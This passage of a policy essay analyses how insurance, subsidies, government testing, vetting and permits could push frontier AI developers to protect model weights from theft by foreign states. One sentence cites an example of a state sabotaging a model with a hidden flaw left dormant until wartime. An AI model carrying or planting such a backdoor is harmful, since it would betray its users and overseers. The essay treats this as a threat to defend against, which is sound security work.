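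Insurers outside Lloyd's often still use wording close to a war exclusion that predates the Second World War. Simmons & Simmons consider the newer exclusions largely untested, so it is also unclear how courts will interpret them.

### Whether quiet theft counts

These exclusions don't clearly fit a quiet theft of weights, because insurers wrote them mainly for destructive attacks. The original *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (November 2021) defined a cyber operation as using a computer to "disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information", which doesn't obviously include copying. The 2023 version added copying to the list, but *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), an alternative from the large reinsurer Munich Re, kept the older list.

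| Wording | Would it exclude the theft of weights by a state in peacetime? |
|---|---|
| Model clause No. 1 (2023) | Yes, if the insurer can show that a state did it |
| Model clause No. 4 (2023) | Only if the theft causes major harm to a country's security or defence |
| Model clause No. 4 (2021) and Munich Re's clause | Probably not, because copying isn't on the list |

Under the 2023 version of No. 4, a state might cause "major detrimental impact" by stealing an unreleased model able to break into military networks, but hardly by stealing an ageing model and using it for translation. The exclusion is therefore most likely to apply to the thefts that do outsiders the most harm. If a developer has warned Congress or its investors about such a theft, its insurer may also cite the warning to argue that the exclusion applies.

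Where the theft happens could also matter, because No. 4 doesn't exclude the effect of an attack on a computer outside the country that suffers the major harm. Suppose a spy copied an American developer's weights from a data centre in Norway and the theft damaged only American security. On a literal reading, the insurer would have to pay, although the same theft from a data centre in Texas would be excluded.

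The insurer must also prove that a state was responsible. The 2021 version of No. 4 relied mainly on the judgment of the government of the country where the computer was, and let the insurer withhold payment until that government decided. The 2023 version requires both sides to consider any reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official accusation. An intelligence agency that knows who stole the weights may keep quiet to protect its sources, and the insurer might then have to pay because it can't prove a state was responsible. If the developer never notices the theft, it won't make a claim.

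### What a cyber policy pays for

A developer whose claim isn't excluded may still recover very little. Security Boulevard's *So You Think You Have Cyber Insurance* (2026) explains that cyber policies pay for responding to an attack, but not for the economic value of stolen intellectual property. They typically cover investigators, lawyers, data restoration and some third-party claims. The insurer Beazley says in a guide to its data-recovery cover that it doesn't pay even for the value of lost data that a client can't restore. A developer whose weights were stolen would have nothing to restore, because it would still have its own copy.

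*Insuring the Unseen* (Johansmeyer, 2025) finds that insurers have generally overlooked losses from economic espionage without specifically excluding them. Intellectual property policies exist, but they cover these losses only in limited cases.

This gap also gives the insurer less reason to care about the developer's security. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in sales, but the policy would cover only the $20 million cost of responding. Cutting the chance of theft from 20 to 2 percent would save the insurer $3.6 million in expected claims. The insurer could sensibly lower the premium by no more than that, which wouldn't persuade anyone to buy a $1 billion security programme.

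### AI exclusions in liability policies

Liability insurance could matter more, because it pays for harm to other people if courts hold the developer responsible. But insurers have begun to exclude AI from it. Optional exclusions for generative AI drafted by the data company Verisk became available for standard American general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for directors' liability and professional liability policies.

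Insurers wrote their AI exclusions for ordinary product harms, such as a chatbot giving harmful advice, rather than for espionage. But a general exclusion for injuries arising from generative AI could easily apply to patients who died because hackers used a stolen model to shut down their hospital. The developer would then have no cover, even if it could show that no state was involved.

Excluding state attacks from coverage doesn't necessarily make a developer less careful. A developer rich enough to pay its own damages would bear the whole loss, so it would have a strong reason to prevent one. But it would lose the insurer's inspections and a premium that falls when its security improves. A poorer developer would lose these too, and it would have less reason to prevent a loss because it could escape most of the damages through bankruptcy.

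### Why insurers avoid the risk

Insurers set prices mainly from past losses, and nobody had confirmed a theft of frontier weights by the end of 2025, so their estimates of the risk may vary widely. If one insurer puts the yearly chance of a $2 billion loss at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, the first would charge $20 million a year to cover its expected loss and the second $400 million. The developer would buy from the first, so the insurer that sells the policy is likely to be one that has underestimated the risk, and cautious insurers will stay out of the market for that reason.

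In *Cyber insurance unpacked*, Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) point out that standard insurance methods assume risks stay fairly stable, which cyber risks don't. Their paper, for the Bank for International Settlements and the international association of insurance regulators, estimates that insurance covers only about 1 percent of the world's cyber losses. Weak demand explains more of this gap than weak supply does, and cover has become cheaper and easier to get. But they think private insurers may be unable to cover some risks alone, including state-sponsored attacks.

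Losses that happen together are especially hard to insure. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance per year of a theft that causes a $2 billion loss, their insurer can expect to pay $1 billion a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of all five happening in one year is 1 in 100,000. If all five developers depend on the same vulnerable software, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10, and the insurer would need $10 billion ready to pay claims. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of customers, too few to smooth out such variation the way car insurers do with millions.

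States also adapt to defences. If an insurer rewards developers for better software security, a state can bribe an engineer instead. By contrast, a home insurer can safely offer a discount for a lock, because a lock that stops most burglars this year will probably stop most of them next year. Most of what insurers know about cyber losses comes from crimes such as ransomware, so they would tend to reward the defences that stop criminals, which developers already have the most reason to buy.

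Johansmeyer, who also works in reinsurance, thinks espionage is insurable. He argues that deliberate attacks needn't be a problem if the insurer can't predict which client they will hit. He says large losses needn't be a problem either, citing a forecast of $16.3 billion in cyber premiums for the industry in 2025. He says a single loss of that size would ruin a year's profits but not the industry.

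His argument works better for industry in general than for frontier AI. An insurer can't guess which of thousands of manufacturers a spy will target, but it can guess quite well which of five leading AI developers will be. The $200 billion disaster in Ramakrishnan's example would also use up about 12 years of those premiums. Insurance for a developer's own lost sales looks much more feasible, though it wouldn't cover most of the harm to outsiders.

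### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

Trout thinks insurance could make frontier developers more careful, but not with the policies now on sale. In his view, it works best for rare, very large accidents that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. Competition gives a developer a reason to avoid minor failures, because customers can leave, but little reason to protect strangers from a catastrophe. Founders may also be too optimistic about such risks, and an insurer has a financial reason to be less optimistic.

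He wants governments to require developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophic risks, including those that insurers usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, ideally as a mutual owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. He prefers strict (no-fault) liability because it leaves lawyers less room to help clients avoid paying.

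Trout warns against a broad insurance requirement that mainly covers routine risks and lets companies choose how to meet it. Under such a requirement, a developer could buy a cheap policy for faulty chatbot advice and remain uninsured against the theft of its best model.

A mutual insurer might also make it easier for developers to trust one another. If every member has to help pay for a theft from one of them, careful members have reason to demand inspections of less careful ones. A developer could then confirm that its rivals were spending money on security. But the inspectors' reports would describe the weaknesses of every leading developer, so the mutual would become a prime target for foreign spies.

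Trout's argument applies only partly to theft by a state. He limits it to accidents, not deliberate attacks, and writes that "Insurers will never replace the police." A theft resembles an accident in that the developer failed to prevent it, but the state acts deliberately, and the insurer has no influence over the state. A mutual would also cover only losses for which the developer is legally liable, so a lost military advantage wouldn't raise anyone's premium. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more AI insurance, though it didn't fund his research.

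### Nuclear and terrorism insurance as models

Governments have sometimes supported insurance for risks that private insurers wouldn't cover alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American nuclear reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the rest, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at about that amount, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

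Frontier developers could afford a similar pool if the losses were moderate. Five of them sharing a $20 billion loss would pay $4 billion each, a small part of Anthropic's cash reserves, for example. A $1 trillion disaster would cost each of them $200 billion, so the government would probably have to cap what they paid. Above the cap, a worse disaster would cost the developers nothing extra, so they would have no financial reason to prevent it. Reactors also have strict safety rules and resident government inspectors, so their safety record doesn't show that the insurance made them safe. Price-Anderson also excludes claims arising from an act of war.

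Terrorism insurance is a different model. After September 11, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Insurers must offer the cover, and once losses are large enough, the government pays 80 percent of what each insurer owes above a deductible. Insurers pay nothing in advance, though the government can recover some of its spending later through surcharges on policies. The act applies only to attacks meant to coerce the public or the government. A spy who secretly copies weights isn't trying to coerce anyone, so Congress would have to write a new definition to cover that kind of theft.

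Free government cover also makes good security less profitable. If the developer is liable for all $20 billion of outsiders' losses and has full private insurance, the $1 billion programme described earlier, which cuts the chance of theft from 20 to 2 percent, lowers its premium by $3.6 billion. If the government covers 80 percent of those losses for free, the premium falls by only $720 million. The developer's own expected loss also falls by $360 million, so the programme saves $1.08 billion in total and still just pays for itself. If the government covers 85 percent, the total saving is $900 million, which is less than the programme costs.

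The government could avoid this by charging for its share according to each developer's security. It probably knows more than private insurers about what foreign intelligence services can do, and it could test a developer's defences before setting the price. It could also refuse to cover any developer below SL4. Either way, it would need inspectors who can judge protection against states, as it would under a mandatory standard. Unlike a standard alone, the insurance would also compensate victims.

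## Public funding and government help with security

Regulators and insurers would need people who can judge whether a developer could stop a foreign intelligence service, and many of those people work for governments. A government could also have these experts help developers directly, or pay for some of the security.

The usual argument for government support is that defence against foreign states is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. A developer that prevents a theft protects hospitals and armies that never paid it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives the example of a foreign state sabotaging a model by planting a hidden flaw and leaving it unused until a war. The flaw would not hurt the company's peacetime profits.

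Model weights are also private property, like the contents of a bank's vault. Banks pay for their own vaults, but nobody expects them to fight off a foreign army. On this view, developers should pay for protection against ordinary thieves, and the public should help with the extra security needed to stop a state.

### What governments can supply

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish argues for a partnership between government and industry, partly because he thinks state hackers are much better than the best commercial testers. Without state-level expertise to test its defenses, a developer that had spent billions on SL5 wouldn't know whether they worked.

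Mitch and colleagues describe a government test in which a team from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, spent eight months attacking a civilian agency as a foreign state would, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. IFP wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command to run test attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' login details.

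Testing the security of five developers each quarter would keep more than 13 teams busy all year if every exercise were as long as CISA's. CISA's testing team shrank in early 2025, and military teams have trouble keeping staff. Developers may also be reluctant to reveal their weaknesses to a government that might then regulate them. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the developer's defenders watch the attack as it happens.

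Governments also know things about attackers that companies don't. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that officials share too much technical detail that companies can get elsewhere, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Suppose a developer thinks a security programme would lower its chance of a $2 billion theft from 5 to 0.5 percent, when the true figures are 20 and 2 percent. Accurate intelligence would raise the developer's estimate of the programme's value from $90 million to $360 million. The higher estimate could justify several smaller improvements, but not a $1 billion programme.

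Secrecy makes such warnings less useful. Officials can brief staff who have security clearances, but those staff can't share everything with colleagues. A declassified summary reaches more people but leaves out sensitive sources. Warnings also don't help if nobody has time to read them. Mitch and colleagues cite several government information-sharing schemes that companies hardly used.

The government could help vet staff by extending security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, though only American citizens would qualify. It could instead check people for links to foreign intelligence services and give the company a pass or fail result. These checks could cover foreign nationals, but some versions would need new legal powers.

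The US government has screened workers in other industries. It checks port workers for criminal records and links to terrorism. A similar programme for chemical plants, which has since expired, identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access. Those checks compared names with a list of known suspects, so they would probably miss a researcher with a clean record whom a foreign state recruited later. They can also flag innocent people, and the agency that handles clearances already has a backlog.

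The state can also use force to protect AI developers' secrets. Ladish points out that network security is useless if someone can walk into a data centre and carry off the hard drives. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants data centres guarded like the most secure military bases. In his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, he also argues that only a government can threaten people with prison for leaking such important secrets.

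### A subsidy of $640 million

Even with expert help, the developer pays most of the cost of security. The $1 billion programme from the earlier examples is worth $360 million to the developer, because it makes a $2 billion loss less likely. A subsidy of slightly more than $640 million would make the developer willing to buy it.

The subsidy could be a good use of public money because it would reduce outsiders' expected losses by $3.6 billion. The taxes that fund it would discourage some work and investment. If this cost the economy an extra 30 cents for each dollar raised, the subsidy would cost another $192 million, and society would still be about $2.8 billion better off.

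Government money achieves less if the developer would have paid for part of the programme anyway. Suppose $100 million of the programme goes on ordinary measures that lower the chance of theft from 20 to 14 percent. They save the developer $120 million, so it would buy them without help. The other $900 million lowers the chance from 14 to 2 percent, which is worth only $240 million to the developer. The government now has to contribute $660 million, and its money reduces outsiders' expected losses by $2.4 billion instead of $3.6 billion.

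That is the cost if the government can pay for only the extra measures. A simple tax credit would cover a percentage of all security spending. The credit would have to be about 73 percent to make the developer buy the whole programme, and it would cost the government $733 million. About $73 million of that would pay for measures the developer would have bought anyway.

A founder who cared enough about people outside the company would have paid for the entire security programme without help, so a subsidy would make the company richer without making anyone safer.

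Officials can't observe what a developer would have done without a subsidy, and the developer has an incentive to say it would have done nothing. It might also postpone security work until the money arrives. Paying only for increases over last year's spending wouldn't solve this, because a fast-growing company's security budget rises anyway. A better rule might be to pay only for measures beyond SL3, because developers have more reason to buy SL3 measures themselves.

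Subsidising each developer's running costs would be far more expensive. If SL5 costs $16 billion a year and saves the developer $360 million, the subsidy would have to be about $15.6 billion a year, or $78 billion for five such developers. At that price, public money is better spent on things developers can share.

A subsidy also doesn't remove the fear of falling behind. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, security cost 2 units, and a developer lost another 3 in business if it alone was secure. If the government refunded the 2, a developer would get 10 if both were secure and 9 if it alone dropped security. But it would get 3 if it alone was secure and 6 if neither was. The refund would turn the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each developer would choose security only if it was more than 75 percent confident that the other would too.

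### Research, buildings and permits

Different kinds of help change different parts of the developer's decision.

| Form of help | What it changes for the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Better security becomes cheaper later | Nobody has to use the results |
| Tax credits | Security spending costs less now | They also pay for spending that would have happened anyway |
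| Shared secure data centres | It doesn't have to build its own | They protect only the work done there |
| Permits or land tied to security | Compliance brings faster growth | The developer may be able to build elsewhere |
| Free government testing | It learns which defences fail | It still has to pay for repairs |
| Full state control | Officials make the decision instead | It concentrates power |

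The case for public funding is clearest for research, because one discovery can help every developer. Suppose a $300 million research project would be worth $100 million to each of five developers. None would pay for it alone, though together they would gain $500 million. IFP wants the American defence research agency DARPA to develop ways of rewriting insecure software and mathematically proving that programs behave as intended. It also wants public money for hardware that resists physical tampering.

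Five developers could, in principle, share the cost without the government. The non-profit SL5 task force has already brought together over 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. But writing a standard is much cheaper than building prototypes, and a company can try to benefit from its rivals' research without contributing.

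IFP wants SL5 to be ready in case the country needs it, without requiring developers to adopt it immediately. That avoids slowing research before the danger justifies it. But Aschenbrenner expects a sudden change to strict security to be much more disruptive than a gradual one, and the tools can't stop thefts until developers use them.

IFP also proposes government-owned SL5 data centres, run with private partners as the Department of Energy's national laboratories are. The programme would start with small pilots that run finished models. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a security programme, but the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says more than $500 billion has gone into new American AI data centres.

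The pilots could also host a model that proved unusually dangerous after training. By then, though, a thief might already have copied it from the developer's ordinary systems. To prevent that, the government would have to provide secure facilities for training and research too.

Faster permits could be a cheaper incentive. In the last part of its *Compute in America* series, IFP proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up approvals and help finance power stations for data centres of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, developers and computing companies would have to protect important AI technology from state attackers.

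Speed matters more to developers than cheap electricity. IFP estimates that a year's power for an AI chip costs about 5 percent of the annualised cost of the chip and its data centre, while a new transmission line takes ten years on average. If a data centre earned $200 million a month in profit, opening it four months early could be worth up to $800 million to the developer. That would make the $1 billion programme worthwhile at little direct cost to taxpayers, though people living nearby could lose some environmental protection.

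The government has attached security conditions to such help before. Companies that took money under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, had to show how they would protect sensitive research, and the Commerce Department can take the money back from companies that break the conditions. Conditions attached to a permit are harder to enforce once the data centre is running. They would also have to cover every other site that held the same weights, or a thief would target those sites instead.

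Developers could avoid strict conditions by building in the Gulf, where governments offer cheap energy and investment. IFP also acknowledges that the existing standards it lists, including the Pentagon's strictest level for contractors, aren't enough to stop the most sophisticated attackers. The government would have to add a standard closer to RAND's SL4 or SL5.

### What governments had done by late 2026

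America's 2025 AI Action Plan adopted some of the cheaper ideas. According to Mitch and colleagues, it proposed creating a centre where companies could share information about threats, collecting more intelligence on AI risks, and sharing more threat information with AI companies. It also called for technical standards for high-security data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies. These standards would mainly protect the government's own work, such as the isolated copy of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran for US intelligence agencies.

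The NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023. It shares intelligence, tests defences and publishes advice, mainly for the defence industry. In 2026, *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, urged the NSA to extend this kind of partnership to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. It also asked for a small pilot to find out what secure facilities for running models would cost.

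The Commerce Department's CAISI tests unreleased models for dangers involving hacking and biological or chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Those tests may show that a model needs strong protection, but they don't show whether its developer provides it.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release.

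The order also directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. AI developers should benefit because they use much of the same software as everyone else, but the main purpose is to protect other organisations from attacks, including attacks that use AI.

The government has also been speeding up permits for data centres. Under a 2025 order, a project can qualify if it costs at least $500 million, adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, has a clear link to national security or receives a special designation, according to Thompson Hine's *AI Data Centers Get Federal Fast Track* (2025). Because a project can qualify on size alone, the criteria do little by themselves to reward better protection of model weights.

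European programmes have somewhat different aims. In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and much of the institute's work is testing models. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants the EU to create its own compute zones. It says the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years and let critical AI applications run on highly secure European cloud services. Such services could protect European users' data without making an American developer's training systems safer.

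### A government project

Aschenbrenner argues for much more government involvement than grants and testing. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI if that were its top priority, even if a private company made its most intense effort to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%. This is one person's estimate, but it fits Aschenbrenner's view that private companies lack the necessary powers and experience.

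A government project would also change who decides how much delay to accept for security. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10 percent slowdown may be bad for one company competing with others, but that a country is better off doing research at 90 percent of full speed and keeping the benefits than losing them all to theft. Officials have more reason than a company to consider harm to the rest of the country, though they might still neglect security if they thought a foreign rival was catching up.

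Combining the companies into one project would leave fewer places to attack. In the earlier example, a state that tried to steal from three secure developers had a 27 percent chance of getting at least one model. With one equally secure project, it would have a 10 percent chance. But the state could concentrate all its people and money on that project, which would probably raise the chance.

Ladish mentions partial nationalisation as a possibility but says he has no clear plan. He also worries about giving a government exclusive control over one of the most powerful technologies ever, since governments have abused such power before. Secrecy would increase the risk of abuse, because fewer outsiders could see what officials were doing with the models.

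Most forms of help don't require that much control. The NSA can test a company's defences without deciding who may use its models. A government that owned the only SL5 data centres would have more influence. It could threaten to shut out a developer during an unrelated dispute, much as the Pentagon used its supply-chain powers against Anthropic. A contract that guaranteed access and let the developer go to court would reduce that risk.

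### Whether the public should pay

Subsidies for rich companies are hard to defend. Anthropic, for example, could pay for the $1 billion programme out of its cash reserves. The government could instead require the company by law to provide the same security at its own expense. Even where only the government can do the work, it could charge developers for it. American nuclear operators cover most of their regulator's budget through fees, and AI developers could pay for testing and vetting in the same way. Public money is easier to justify for research whose results are available to everyone.

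Governments have also failed to protect their own secrets. Ladish describes how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including fingerprints and personal details applicants had disclosed to get security clearances. The CIA kept its records elsewhere, which put officers posing as diplomats at risk because China could look for embassy staff missing from the stolen database. The United States had to withdraw some officers from their posts.

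Government vetting of AI researchers would create another collection of secrets that a foreign state could use for blackmail. Officials could reduce this risk by telling companies only whether a researcher passed and deleting most of the details afterwards, though continuous monitoring would require them to keep some. The breach is also a reason not to make the government responsible for all of the companies' security. Ladish wants companies to do much of the defensive work because they understand their own systems, can pay engineers more than the government can, and have less bureaucracy.

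Government help could also make developers less careful. A company that expects free testing might cut its own testing team, and after a theft it could blame the agency that had approved its defences. The government could require each developer to keep its own testing team and fix serious flaws by a deadline. It could also pay grants in stages, as developers pass realistic tests, so that they couldn't collect the full subsidy for a security programme they never finished.
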